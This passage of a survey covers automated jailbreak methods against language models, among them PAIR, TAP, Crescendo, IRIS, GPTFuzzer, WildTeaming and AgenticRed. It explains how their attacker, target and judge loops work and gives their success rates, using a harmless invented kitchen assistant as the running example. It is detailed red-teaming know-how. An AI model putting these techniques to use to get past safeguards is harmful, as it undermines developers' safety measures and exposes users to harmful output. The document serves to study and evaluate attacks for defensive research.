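The following run of TAP against the kitchen assistant is invented, including the scores. The seed request is to say how long a loaf needs in the oven. To keep the tree small, the attacker writes two variations per round, and TAP keeps only the best prompt.

| Round | What the prompt asks for | Topic check | Reply | Invented score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A scene from a novel in which a baker makes a loaf | Keep | A charming scene with no times in it | 4 |
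| 1 | How long leeks take to roast | Delete | None, because the program doesn't send it | None |
| 2 | The same scene, with frequent glances at the kitchen clock | Keep | The loaf goes in at six and comes out "when golden" | 6 |
| 2 | The oven time, for a food inspector | Keep | A refusal | 1 |
| 3 | The scene again, accurate enough to satisfy a professional baker | Keep | The loaf bakes for 35 minutes at 220°C | 10 |
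| 3 | The baker's life story | Delete | None, because the program doesn't send it | None |

The attacker writes six prompts and the target sees four.

The charming scene scored a 4 in the first round. A yes-or-no judge would have given it the same score as a refusal, and the program would have had no basis for keeping it. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) argues for continuous scores because a binary judge doesn't show the attacker any partial progress on requests it hasn't yet broken, so it can't build a partial success into a full one. PAIR copes better with a binary judge because its attacker can also read the scene, whereas TAP's second pruning uses only the scores.

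### The original results

With the open model Mixtral as attacker, PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 harmful requests against the open model Vicuna-13B, 73% against Gemini Pro and 48% against GPT-4. It succeeded on 4% against Llama-2, and on 3% and 0% against two early Claude models. The baseline, GCG, uses the target's weights to search for a string of characters that jailbreaks it, and needed about 256,000 queries per request. PAIR's successful attacks took an average of 10 to 56 queries, depending on the target.

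Mehrotra and colleagues then compared TAP with PAIR on 50 AdvBench requests. Vicuna-13B was the attacker for both, and GPT-4 was the judge.

| Target | PAIR success | PAIR queries | TAP success | TAP queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |

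These numbers are dated, and the comparison was not quite even. PAIR presumably stopped at 60 queries, since it failed on every request against Llama-2 and averaged exactly 60.0, while TAP could use several hundred. This difference in limits matters little for the GPT models, where TAP did better with fewer queries. But on Claude 3 Opus, TAP used about twice as many queries as PAIR, which may explain some of its lead. GPT-4 both guided the search and graded the result. When people judged the replies instead, TAP's lead on GPT-4 Turbo shrank from 40 points to 18.

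### Crescendo: letting the conversation build up

In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) also let the target remember the conversation. Their attack, Crescendo, starts with a harmless question related to the forbidden subject and moves towards the seed request in small steps, each referring to something the target has just written. With the kitchen assistant, it might ask about the history of village bakeries, then about the loaf the villagers liked best, and then how they made it.

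The automated version, Crescendomation, keeps two histories. The target's history contains the conversation so far, and the attacker's contains every question it has sent, a summary of each reply and the judge's scores. If the target refuses, the program deletes the refused question from the target's history but keeps a record of the refusal in the attacker's, and the attacker rephrases the question. The attacker may backtrack like this up to ten times. Users of some chat websites can backtrack in the same way by editing their last message.

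Russinovich and colleagues allowed ten rounds per conversation and ran ten independent conversations for each request, for a maximum of 100 messages. GPT-4 served as both attacker and judge. As judge, it would mark a reply as a failure for breaking safety rules, even after finding that the reply had completed the task. The researchers added a second judge to check the first one's explanations and overturn such verdicts.

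On 50 AdvBench requests against GPT-4, 56.2% of conversations succeeded on average, and 98% of requests succeeded at least once in ten tries. PAIR's figures in the same test were 40.0% and 76%. Against Gemini Pro, Crescendo averaged 82.6% and PAIR 33.0%. (The paper's claim of "29-61% higher performance" on GPT-4 expresses the gap as a share of Crescendo's own rate. In percentage points, the lead over the four rival attacks was 16 to 34.)

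The small steps seem to matter. In one test, the goal was to get Llama-2-70B to write a paragraph containing a particular swear word. After two preparatory questions on the history of swearing, the final question referred to the word only as "it", and the probability of a compliant opening was 99.9%. Without the first preparatory question, the probability was 17.3%. When the final question named the word indirectly instead of saying "it", the probability fell below 1%, even after both preparatory questions. These figures come from a single conversation and cover only the first word of the reply. The target apparently complies more readily when the forbidden term appears in its own text and not in the user's question.

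It is less clear whether the attacker needs to adapt its questions to the replies. The attack by Cheng and colleagues, one of the four rivals, prepares its preliminary questions in advance. It averaged 35.6% against GPT-4 and 42.4% against Gemini Pro, well below Crescendo, but it also couldn't backtrack. *MT-JailBench* (2026) notes that when one multi-turn attack beats another, the cause may be better prompts, better decisions about when to retry or change direction, or just a larger budget. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports 86% success over five turns, compared with 35% in a single turn, and attributes the difference to gradual steering, though five turns also give the attacker more chances to succeed.

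*M2S* (2025) condenses a multi-turn jailbreak into one prompt, which often works as well as the conversation or better. In an earlier small test by Cheng and colleagues, however, putting everything in one message roughly halved the success rate. Perhaps the conversation is sometimes most useful for finding the right material, which the attacker can then send in one prompt.

Two studies that report results for "Crescendo" may have run rather different attacks. *PsychoPass* (2026) uses the implementation in PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source red-teaming toolkit, with eight turns and two backtracks. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) uses the same toolkit with ten turns and ten backtracks.

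### The target as its own attacker

*GPT-4 Jailbreaks Itself with Near-Perfect Success Using Self-Explanation* (Ramesh, Dou and Xu, 2024) introduces IRIS, a method that uses the same model as attacker and target. When the model refuses a request, the program asks it to explain the refusal and then to modify the request, for up to four rounds. The explanation has to come first because a well-aligned model tends to refuse if asked directly to improve a failed attack. Once the model stops refusing, the program asks it to rate the harmfulness of its own reply and to raise the rating.

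The loop has no judge model. The program treats any reply of fewer than 20 words as a refusal and any longer reply as progress, even if it is a long refusal. People judged the final replies, so this crude rule affects the search but not the reported success rates.

Each round takes up to three calls, one each for the attempt, the explanation and the modification. With four rounds and the final step, Ramesh and colleagues give the maximum as $3 \times 4 + 1 = 13$. Their algorithm can't reach 13, because it takes the final step only after an attempt has worked, and that attempt needs no explanation or modification. IRIS succeeded on 98% of 50 AdvBench requests against GPT-4 with an average of 6.7 calls. TAP's 28.8 queries for the same target leave out calls to its attacker and evaluator, so the difference in total calls is larger than the difference between these two figures.

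The refinement loop accounts for only part of the attack's success. With two tries per request, the loop alone succeeded on 68% of requests against GPT-4 and 54% against GPT-4 Turbo, and adding the final step raised these rates to 100% and 98%. The final step asks the target model to make a given text more harmful. On GPT-4 Turbo, this step succeeded 74% of the time even when Ramesh and colleagues supplied completely irrelevant text, so the loop was nearly optional for that model.

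IRIS also needs a target that will comply with the refinement, and the Claude 3 models did not. However, prompts refined on GPT-4 Turbo and followed by the final step succeeded on 80% of requests against Claude 3 Opus.

*Break Me If You Can* (Kulshreshtha, Su and colleagues, 2026) turns self-attack into a tree search called SLIP. The target first writes a pool of sample questions and answers, some harmless and some harmful, on a pretext that doesn't mention the seed request. A program picks the three samples closest in meaning to the seed request and asks the target to expand on each. If no expansion satisfies the judge, the program finds which important words of the seed request are still missing and asks the target for new samples that include them. For the kitchen assistant, the closest sample might be about keeping soup warm in the oven, and the missing word would be "loaf". The paper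 calls this self-jailbreaking, which slightly overstates the target's role, since the target does the writing but the program chooses the words and directs the search.

They also ran the older loops against models released in 2025. The table shows the loops' success rates on AdvBench, as judged by a majority vote of three models.

| Target | PAIR | TAP | Crescendo | SLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 49.2% | 79.4% | 88.1% | 98.6% |
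| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.3% | 80.2% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.4% | 65.7% | 40.6% | 94.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7% | 48.5% | 43.8% | 61.4% |

Small gaps in these results mean little, since even SLIP's rate on DeepSeek-V3 is 98.9% in one of the paper's tables and 88.3% in another, but the broad pattern is still informative. PAIR, the oldest loop here, worked on about half the requests against GPT-5.1 and hardly any against the two Claude models. Methods that search more widely or use several turns did much better on all four models.

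SLIP averaged 7.9 calls per successful jailbreak, including calls to a small model that repairs badly formatted output but excluding calls to the judges. This average leaves out failed searches. At the default settings, the tree can grow to $1 + 6 + 36 + 216 = 259$ nodes, each taking one query to create and three to inspect, so a failed search could use over a thousand queries. Averaging only over successes also affects comparisons between papers. Chao and colleagues averaged PAIR's queries this way, while Mehrotra and colleagues averaged over all requests, which they believe partly explains why their figures for PAIR are higher.

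### What feedback adds

Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, asked whether a more informative judge makes the loop more efficient. The judge in their attack, JSB, is a model called Jev, which gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing an evaluation. In one call, it estimates whether the target engaged with the request and how relevant, specific and complete the reply is. The score is

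$$m = P_{\text{engage}} \times S$$

where $P_{\text{engage}}$ is the probability that the target at least partly complied, and $S$ is how specific the reply is, from 0 to 1. Suppose the kitchen assistant almost certainly engages, with a probability of 0.9, but offers only generalities about bread, for which $S$ is one third. Then $m$ is 0.3.

The program converts $m$ to a scale from 1 to 10 (4 in this example) and sends the attacker that score, a sentence naming the reply's main weakness and an instruction for the next attempt. The attacker never receives the original numbers. If the target engaged and the score improved, the instruction is to work on specificity or completeness, whichever is lower. Otherwise, the program switches to another approach from a small library. Once a thread has tried every approach in the library, it restarts from the best conversation found in any thread.

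The baselines were PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo, which draws on a library of strategies built beforehand. All four methods used Mixtral as the attacker, and each used its own judge to steer the attack. A separate classifier graded the final replies, so an attack could not raise its measured success rate just by scoring well with its own judge. These are the success rates on 100 AdvBench requests with ten queries to the target.

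| Target | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | TAP | JSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models, average | 58.8% | 59.6% | 72.6% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39% | 44% | 67% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22% | 22% | 62% | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 4% | 15% | 19% |

Because the budget is fixed, the comparison shows extra successes, not queries saved. The clearest saving comes from JSB's stopping rule, which ends the search once $m$ passes a threshold. On the open models, a threshold of 0.8 gave 90.6% success with an average of 13.0 queries. Raising it to 0.9 increased the average to 22.3 queries without improving the success rate. More queries did help against the hardest target, Claude Haiku 5.5, where JSB's success rate rose from 14% with five queries to 31% with forty. TAP reached 25% with forty.

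JSB also depended less on having a strong attacker. When Tan and colleagues replaced Mixtral with the weaker Vicuna-13B and attacked Qwen2.5-7B, JSB's success rate fell from 86% to 78%, while TAP's fell from 76% to 32%. This may be because JSB's program makes decisions that the other methods leave to the attacker.

The study doesn't isolate the value of feedback. Tan and colleagues varied the budget, the threshold and the attacker, but did not test removing the diagnostic sentence alone. JSB runs six threads. If they take turns, a budget of ten queries allows six opening prompts and only four revisions, and a budget of five allows no revisions. With five queries, JSB already led the best baseline by 12 to 14 points on three of the open models, so in that case the lead can't come from feedback to the attacker. It would have to come from the variety of the opening prompts, or from Jev being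 better at picking the best of five replies.

PAIR's results raise a similar doubt about how much the exchange between attacker and target contributes. Chao and colleagues write that the method relies critically on this exchange, but a success on the first attempt doesn't depend on it. When they removed the attacker's notes on how to improve, success against Vicuna fell only from 93% to 87%. Removing the example prompts from the attacker's instructions reduced it to 76%.

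The defence in *D-Judge* (2026) interferes with the loop by rewriting the target's replies so that harmless text looks more harmful to the attacker's judge. The attack may then stop early without succeeding, or refine its prompts in the wrong direction. In a related test on X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack involving several models, success fell as the researchers skipped further revision on more of the turns where the score had not improved. This is good evidence that revision helps X-Teaming, but weaker evidence about the scores themselves, because the attack also lost chances to revise.

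The results suggest that varied prompts and good selection account for much of the success against easy targets, where there is often little left to revise after a few attempts. Feedback probably matters more against hard targets. A fair test would give two attackers the same opening prompts, judge and budget, but let only one read the target's replies.

### Where the loop breaks

The attacker model sometimes refuses to write adversarial prompts. Chao and colleagues tried three attackers and found GPT-3.5 the weakest, with a 69% success rate against Vicuna compared with Mixtral's 88%. They suspect its safety training was one reason. Russinovich and colleagues likewise warn that an aligned attacker may resist writing Crescendo prompts.

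An attacker that cooperates may still repeat itself. Mehrotra and colleagues found that many of PAIR's first prompts followed nearly identical strategies, probably because every stream starts from the same conversation. Thirty streams can therefore produce far fewer than thirty distinct strategies. Branching helps because it soon gives the attacker different conversation histories to work from.

The attacker also drifts off topic. In tests by Mehrotra and colleagues, most of the prompts that PAIR's attacker wrote were off-topic. They found that leaving a few of these in the attacker's history, where it might have seen and corrected the mistake, made the next prompt more likely to be off-topic as well. Crescendo exploits much the same tendency in the target. TAP's topic check therefore saves queries and also keeps bad examples away from the attacker.

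The most troublesome failure is a false positive, where the judge marks a harmless reply as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) points out that an attack becomes more likely to get at least one false positive as it samples more replies. If a judge makes this mistake on 1% of harmless replies, independently each time, the chance of at least one false positive over PAIR's 90 queries is $1 - 0.99^{90}$, or about 60%. Mehrotra and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 13% for their GPT-4 judge. The loop stops at the first apparent success, so it would return the failed prompt and end the search.

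An attacker can learn to exploit a judge's errors as well as benefit from them by chance. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* warns that repeatedly training an attacker on a judge's scores can amplify the judge's errors, until the attacker is optimising for those errors instead of harmful replies. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports a case in which an automated attacker raised its score through repetition, which exploited a known bias of language models but revealed nothing useful about the defence under attack.

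A judge can also consistently apply the wrong definition. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, automated Crescendo scored 54.2% against a model with circuit breakers, a defence that works inside the model to disrupt harmful output. The researchers gave the scoring model written criteria for success, but its verdicts did not always match their own definition, so they repeated five of the attacks by hand.

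## Where the attacker's ideas come from

An attacker model without guidance tends to repeat a few tactics, partly because language models favour likely text. When asked for a new approach, it often rewords a familiar one. *STAR* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) repeatedly asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for jailbreak strategies and measured how far apart they were in meaning. The average distance was 0.16, on a scale where 0 means identical, compared with 0.35 for a list of 100 strategies that a model had been told to make distinct.

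Feedback narrows the range further. If a story about a baker gets the kitchen assistant to give the oven time, the loop of attacker, target and judge favours more stories about bakers. Liu and colleagues call this narrowing strategy collapse. Some researchers reward variety while training the attacker, but most of the remedies below give the attacker a store of outside material and a rule for choosing what to try next.

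### Counting different successes

Most measures of variety start from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. For $n$ attacks with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_n$, the average similarity is

$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

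and the average distance is 1 minus this. An average over all pairs can miss small clumps of near-copies, so some researchers also measure each attack's distance to its nearest neighbours. Others sort the attacks into groups and compute the Simpson index, $1 - \sum_i x_i^2$, where $x_i$ is the share of attacks in group $i$. This is the chance that two random draws come from different groups. It is 0 if every attack belongs to one group and 0.8 if the attacks divide equally among five.

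None of these measures includes the success rate. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (Jiang, Rao and colleagues, 2024) combines success rate with diversity in one score, the average of $S_1$ to $S_5$. Here $S_i$ is the share of seed requests for which an attack finds at least $i$ different successful prompts in 30 attempts. Prompts count as different if their embedding similarity is below 0.75.

Suppose two attackers each get 30 attempts at ten baking questions. Attacker A finds one story that works for all ten questions, but nothing else it tries works. Attacker B finds five different prompts for each of eight questions and fails on the other two.

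| Invented example | At least one success | At least two, three, four or five | Average of $S_1$ to $S_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker A | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| Attacker B | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A has a higher ordinary success rate than B but scores much worse on the other measure. If the developer trains the assistant not to be fooled by that story, none of A's prompts will work, but most of B's probably still will.

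Real attacks can differ just as much. AutoDAN, an older attack that evolves human-written prompts with a genetic algorithm, succeeded on 89.3% of requests against Vicuna-7B but scored only 19.4 on the combined measure, where an attack that never finds a second different prompt can score at most 20. PAIR succeeded on 94.3% of requests and scored 59.5. WildTeaming, Jiang and colleagues' own method, succeeded on 93.1% and scored 88.1.

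How varied a method's attacks appear depends on the measure. Average similarity across all successful attacks on Vicuna was nearly the same for PAIR (0.530) and WildTeaming (0.527), but WildTeaming's attacks used 55 kinds of tactic, compared with 27 for PAIR. Both methods used the same requests, so the embeddings behind the similarity scores may mostly reflect the prompts' subject matter rather than their tactics.

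### Mutating existing prompts

The simplest source is a collection of prompts that people have already written. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) starts with a pool of 77 human-written jailbreak templates, each with a blank for the request. It adapts fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program many altered inputs and keeps the ones that cause trouble. In each round, the fuzzer picks a template, and ChatGPT writes a new one in the same style, merges it with another, adds an opening, shortens it or rephrases it. The fuzzer fills in the blank and sends the prompt to the target model, and a small classifier judges the reply. The fuzzer adds new templates that work to the pool and discards the rest.

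A common rule for picking the next template, called UCB, gives each one the score

$$\bar{r} + c\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{n+1}}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the template's average reward so far, $n$ is how often the program has picked it, $N$ is the total number of rounds and $c$ is a constant. The square root favours templates that the program has rarely picked. Even so, the program can pick an early successful template so often that its descendants dominate the search.

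Yu and colleagues therefore arranged the templates in a family tree. The program starts at the root and moves down by choosing the child with the best score, but it may stop at any step and use an older template. It also gives less credit for successes deeper in the tree. A reward $r$ at depth $\ell$ becomes $\max(r - \alpha\ell, \beta)$, where $\alpha$ is the penalty per level and $\beta$ is the minimum reward.

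They tested these rules on Llama-2-7B with 100 harmful questions and a limit of 50,000 messages. The table shows the share of questions the model answered with the best template, and the share it answered with at least one of the best five.

| How the program picks a template | Best template | Best five |
|---|---|---|
| No search, human-written templates only | 20% | 47% |
| At random | 37% | 55% |
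| In rotation | 29% | 59% |
| UCB | 55% | 81% |
| Family tree | 60% | 87% |

Using past rewards in any form accounts for most of the improvement over random choice, since the tree adds only five or six questions to UCB's total. The search chose its best templates on the same 100 questions that produced these scores, though the templates also beat the baselines on 100 new questions in another test. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their templates often share expressions and structure, and that the method has difficulty finding new kinds of attack.

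Repeated mutation also relies on the assumption that each change adds to the effect of earlier ones. In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this with twelve rewriting techniques, including translation, paraphrase and fictional framing. They applied all 132 ordered pairs to the 520 AdvBench requests and sent the results to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek's chat model. They counted a pair as a success if both techniques were still recognisable in the final prompt and the pair outperformed each technique used alone.

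Only 5–14% of pairs passed, depending on the target, and no pair passed on all three. Techniques often interfered with each other. For example, if the first scrambled the letters, the second usually had little usable text left to modify. Fictional framing was by far the strongest technique alone, with success rates of 47–70%, compared with an average of 7–15% for all twelve. Putting a weak technique before it worked better than the weak technique alone but worse than fictional framing alone.

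The 5–14% figure is partly due to the scoring rules. Bugnot and colleagues excluded the pairs whose techniques survived together least often, roughly half of the total, so even a perfect result would have been about 50%. The result is also compatible with GPTFuzzer's findings. Their program applied both changes blindly, whereas GPTFuzzer tests after each change and discards the failures, so it can benefit from a rare combination that works.

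### Tactics from real conversations

WildTeaming stores tactics instead of whole prompts. Jiang and colleagues took the tactics from two public collections of conversations with chatbots, whose users had not been told to attack anything. They kept about 16,850 prompts that a moderation system had flagged and that drew a harmful reply from a model with light safety training. They read about 200 of these and listed 35 tactics by hand. GPT-4 then labelled the tactics in every prompt and described any new ones, and a program merged descriptions that meant the same thing, which left 5,688 distinct tactics.

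That number is hard to compare with other sources because the sample is so large. In two samples closer to each other in size, 666 human-written jailbreak templates contained 510 distinct tactics, and 400 prompts from PAIR contained 162.

WildTeaming attacks by picking a few tactics at random and having Mixtral apply them to the seed request. Two small classifiers discard prompts that have drifted off topic or become harmless, and Mixtral generates new ones. In a test on Vicuna, these filters raised the combined score from 83.4 to 86.8 and reduced the average number of queries to the first success from 3.64 to 2.46. The ordinary success rate was 95.1% with or without them.

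The requests came from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests with its own judge. Against GPT-4, WildTeaming and PAIR succeeded at almost the same rate (79.9% and 78.6%), but their combined scores were 60.1 and 44.9. Choosing at random from a large store was enough to produce this difference.

Random choice also wastes many attempts. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, kept WildTeaming's materials but added a small neural network that learns which combinations work. The materials contain 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics, which make about 670 million possible pairs. In each round, the program draws 500 pairs at random, the network chooses one, and Mixtral turns it into a prompt. LlamaGuard-2 judges the target's reply, and the network learns from the verdict.

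The network chooses by Thompson sampling. For each pair $k$ it predicts an average reward $\mu_k$ and an uncertainty $\sigma_k$, then draws a random number

$$\hat{r}_k \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_k, \sigma_k^2)$$

and the pair with the highest draw wins. An unfamiliar pair has a large $\sigma_k$, so it sometimes wins despite a mediocre prediction. One setting controls the size of the uncertainty, and with it how much the program explores. The network can be tiny, with 2,201 weights, because its inputs are embeddings. A success with one privacy request therefore raises its predictions for similar requests too.

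Zymet and colleagues ran 10,000 attempts with each version. These are the results against Llama-3-70B.

| How the program picks a pair | Success per attempt | Different requests that succeeded | Average similarity of those requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, as in WildTeaming | 8.8% | 864 | 0.146 |
| Network set to explore | 15.5% | 1,321 | 0.152 |
| Network set to exploit | 45.0% | 1,052 | 0.240 |

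The exploring version clearly improved on random choice, with more successes and almost as much variety. The exploiting version succeeded five times as often as random choice, but it used each successful request about four times on average and concentrated on a narrower set of subjects. It still found more different requests than random choice because it had so many more successes. This means a raw count can rise while the attacks become more alike.

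These success rates also need careful interpretation, because the network chooses the request as well as the tactic. An attacker that may ask the kitchen assistant about anything in the oven can raise its success rate by asking about pancakes instead of bread. This seems to have happened here, since the exploiting version narrowed its range of requests much more than its range of tactics. Zymet and colleagues suggest that their targets guard against particular subjects more than particular tactics.

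In a separate test on 400 HarmBench requests, the network could choose only the tactic. It succeeded on 93.4% of requests against Llama-3-70B, while the best older method, AutoDAN-Turbo, had reached 67.2% in an earlier paper. But the network had up to 150 attempts per request, and the comparison didn't include choosing tactics at random. With a 2% chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 150 independent attempts is 95%, so random choice might have done well too.

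### Inventing strategies and remembering attacks

A store of mined tactics contains only what somebody has already tried. STAR attempts to get beyond it by generating strategies before any prompts. Liu and colleagues began with 100 strategies from a language model. For each one they found a steering vector, a list of numbers that makes Qwen3-4B describe that strategy when a program adds it to the model's internal activity. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the main directions $c_i$ in which the 100 vectors differ. A new vector is

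$$v_{\text{new}} = \mu + \sum_i w_i c_i, \qquad w_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \lambda_i)$$

where $\mu$ is the average vector and $\lambda_i$ is how much the originals vary in direction $i$. With the new vector added, Qwen3-4B describes a strategy that may not be on the original list. Another copy of Qwen3-4B, which they trained with reinforcement learning, turns the strategy and a seed request into a prompt.

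The average distance between 500 of STAR's strategies was 0.51, compared with 0.32 for 500 from AutoDAN-Turbo. Other measures showed a smaller difference. The Simpson index, for example, was 0.955 for STAR and 0.947 for AutoDAN-Turbo, so both sets were spread over many groups. The measurements include strategies that don't work, so an odd but useless strategy can increase the average distance as much as a good one.

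Liu and colleagues measured success rates by applying each method's five most effective strategies or prompts to 100 harmful questions. Against Llama-2-7B, which was also the target in training, STAR reached 77%, AutoDAN-Turbo 45%, GPTFuzzer 38% and PAIR 25%. STAR scored 83% on GPT-4 Turbo, only one point ahead of GPTFuzzer, and 89% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, only three points ahead.

The new strategies add variety but explain little of this success, most of which comes from the trained model that writes the prompts. Five strategies drawn at random reached 75% success on Llama-2-7B, almost as high as the best five. Starting from 20 strategies instead of 100 reduced the average distance from 0.50 to 0.18, but success stayed at about 76%. Without reinforcement learning, the prompt-writing model reached only 30%. Adding GPTFuzzer's mutations to STAR raised success but made the strategies less varied,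 another case of strategy collapse.

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps a library of whole attack methods, with a record of how each has performed. The library starts with four known attacks, including PAIR and a jailbreak prompt written by a human expert. An agent, a language model that carries out a task in several steps with software tools, searches for recent research papers on jailbreaking, picks promising methods, writes code for them, and tests the code on a few HarmBench requests. The agent revises any attack that succeeds less than 30% of the time. This process added eight attacks.

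During an attack, the memory holds earlier requests and the methods used on them, each method's success rate and cost, how well different combinations of methods have worked, and everything tried so far on the current request. A language model reads the entries for similar past requests and chooses the next method. Its instructions are to balance combinations that have worked well against ones that have rarely been tried. The user can supply a specific request or just a category of risk, in which case another model writes the requests.

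On 240 HarmBench requests, AutoRedTeamer succeeded 82% of the time against Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 67% for AutoDAN-Turbo and 60% for both PAIR and TAP. It averaged 14 model calls per request, about half as many as PAIR. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it succeeded 28% of the time, and the next best result was 14%, from the human expert's prompt in AutoRedTeamer's library. On GPT-4o, it succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 76% for AutoDAN-Turbo.

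The four original attacks alone had a 75% success rate against Llama-3.1-70B, and the agent's additions alone had a 78% success rate. Combining the two libraries added only a few points. The agent can evidently build a useful library from published research, but this comparison tests the library's contents and doesn't show how much the memory helps in choosing from them.

### Searching over whole workflows

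In all these methods, people designed the procedure and a program filled in the details. Yuan, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTICRED*, let a language model write the procedure too. GPT-5 receives an archive of attack programs with their success rates, plus ready-made functions for querying the target and the judge. It writes several new programs, each a complete workflow that takes a seed request and returns a prompt. A small set of requests decides which program survives:

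$$A_{n+1} = \arg\max_{A \in \mathcal{C}_n} \text{ASR}(A, T, J, d)$$

Here $\mathcal{C}_n$ is the set of new programs, $T$ the target, $J$ the judge, $d$ the small set of requests and ASR the attack success rate. The winning program goes through a full evaluation and joins the archive, and the cycle repeats. Later programs receive a list of failed prompts to avoid resending them.

The best programs succeeded on 96% of HarmBench requests against Llama-2-7B, 98% against Llama-3-8B and 100% against Qwen3-8B. The strongest hand-designed baselines reached 60%, 88% and 83%. The programs also worked unchanged on models that were not used in the search. The table compares them with X-Teaming, whose figures come from another paper.

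| Target | AgenticRed | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 75.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 47.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 67.9% |

Some of AgenticRed's success may come from the judge's mistakes. Five people checked 200 replies and agreed with 91% of the judge's passes, but the judge had also passed a quarter of the replies they considered failures.

The search depends heavily on its original archive and on the model that designs new programs. When Yuan and colleagues removed the better of the two systems in the archive, progress stopped after the second generation. When they used DeepSeek-R1 instead of GPT-5 as the designer, the programs never matched the best results.

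The designs became repetitive too. In ten generations of programs for attacking Llama-2-7B, GPT-5 used prompt templates ten times, genetic mutation and merging ten times, and a technique for discouraging refusals eight times. In effect, it kept producing something close to GPTFuzzer. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the red-teaming literature in the model's training data. Automating the design therefore seems to shift the repetition from prompts to programs.

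They also tried selecting programs for novelty, measured as the average distance between a successful prompt and its nearest neighbours among earlier successes. The successful prompts then became more varied with every generation, but this doesn't show that the programs were more varied.

### Starting from written policies

A fixed list of seed requests also limits what an attacker can find. If the kitchen assistant's developer tests 200 baking questions and trains the assistant on the failures, its score may improve only because it has memorised the list. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from written policies, each describing a class of forbidden replies. The developer would write "no baking instructions" once, and the attacker would generate the questions.

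The policies are LlamaGuard's 14 categories of unsafe content. For each category, Gemma 3 writes 20,000 prompts from the policy's text alone, without any human-written tactics. The target, Llama-3.1-8B, answers every prompt five times, and a prompt counts as successful only if LlamaGuard judges all five replies unsafe. The basic version relies on the large number of prompts and doesn't revise them based on the replies.

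Hu and colleagues report three measures besides the average success rate. Coverage is the share of policies on which more than 10% of prompts succeed. Diversity is the average number of topics among up to 1,000 successful prompts per policy. Fidelity concerns how much the prompts resemble those of real users. It uses perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is to a language model, in this case one trained on real user prompts:

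$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{P} \sum_{p=1}^{P} \frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{real}}}{\text{PPL}_p}$$

$P$ is the number of policies, and a value of 1 would mean the generated prompts were on average about as predictable as real ones.

To increase diversity, the researchers show Gemma an earlier successful prompt and tell it to choose another topic. To increase fidelity, they blend Gemma's word probabilities with those of the model trained on user prompts. They also train versions of Gemma with direct preference optimisation, using successful prompts as the preferred examples. Removing near-duplicates from the training data increases diversity, and adding pairs that favour natural wording increases fidelity.

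| Version of the attacker | Policies covered, of 14 | Average success | Diversity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Untrained, told to change topic | 8 | 16.3% | 225 | 0.474 |
| Untrained, blended with user style | 8 | 12.6% | 176 | 0.498 |
| Trained on successes | 13 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained, near-duplicates removed | 12 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
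| Trained, natural wording favoured | 12 | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
| Trained with both changes | 12 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Training on successes alone more than doubled the success rate, but it reduced diversity and made the prompts less natural. Removing near-duplicates almost doubled diversity and lowered the success rate by about four points, which looks like a good tradeoff for a developer. Favouring natural wording lowered the success rate slightly more than that and also reduced diversity somewhat.

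The last version beats the untrained attacker on every measure, so improving one measure doesn't always make another worse. Hu and colleagues call their method Pareto optimal, meaning that no measure can improve without another getting worse. The table can't establish that, since it only compares the settings they tried. Coverage is also a coarse measure, because a policy with a 9% success rate counts the same as one with 0%.

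Policies help with the problem of unlisted requests only if the attacker can handle policies it has not trained on. In one test, Gemma trained on the nine policies that the untrained version had covered, and its success rate on unseen policies rose too, passing the 10% threshold on four of them. But with more than 3,000 training examples per policy, results on the unseen policies got worse, apparently because Gemma had overfit to tactics that suited the original nine.

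Hu and colleagues also tested what happens when the developer responds. They trained the target to refuse the successful prompts, then retrained the attacker against the new target. After two rounds of this, the attacker's success rate had fallen from 48.4% to 39.4%, and its diversity from 321 topics to 306. An untrained attacker's success rate fell from 21.1% to 13.7%. The target had learned to refuse many of the prompts it was trained on, but the retrained attacker still found many others that worked.

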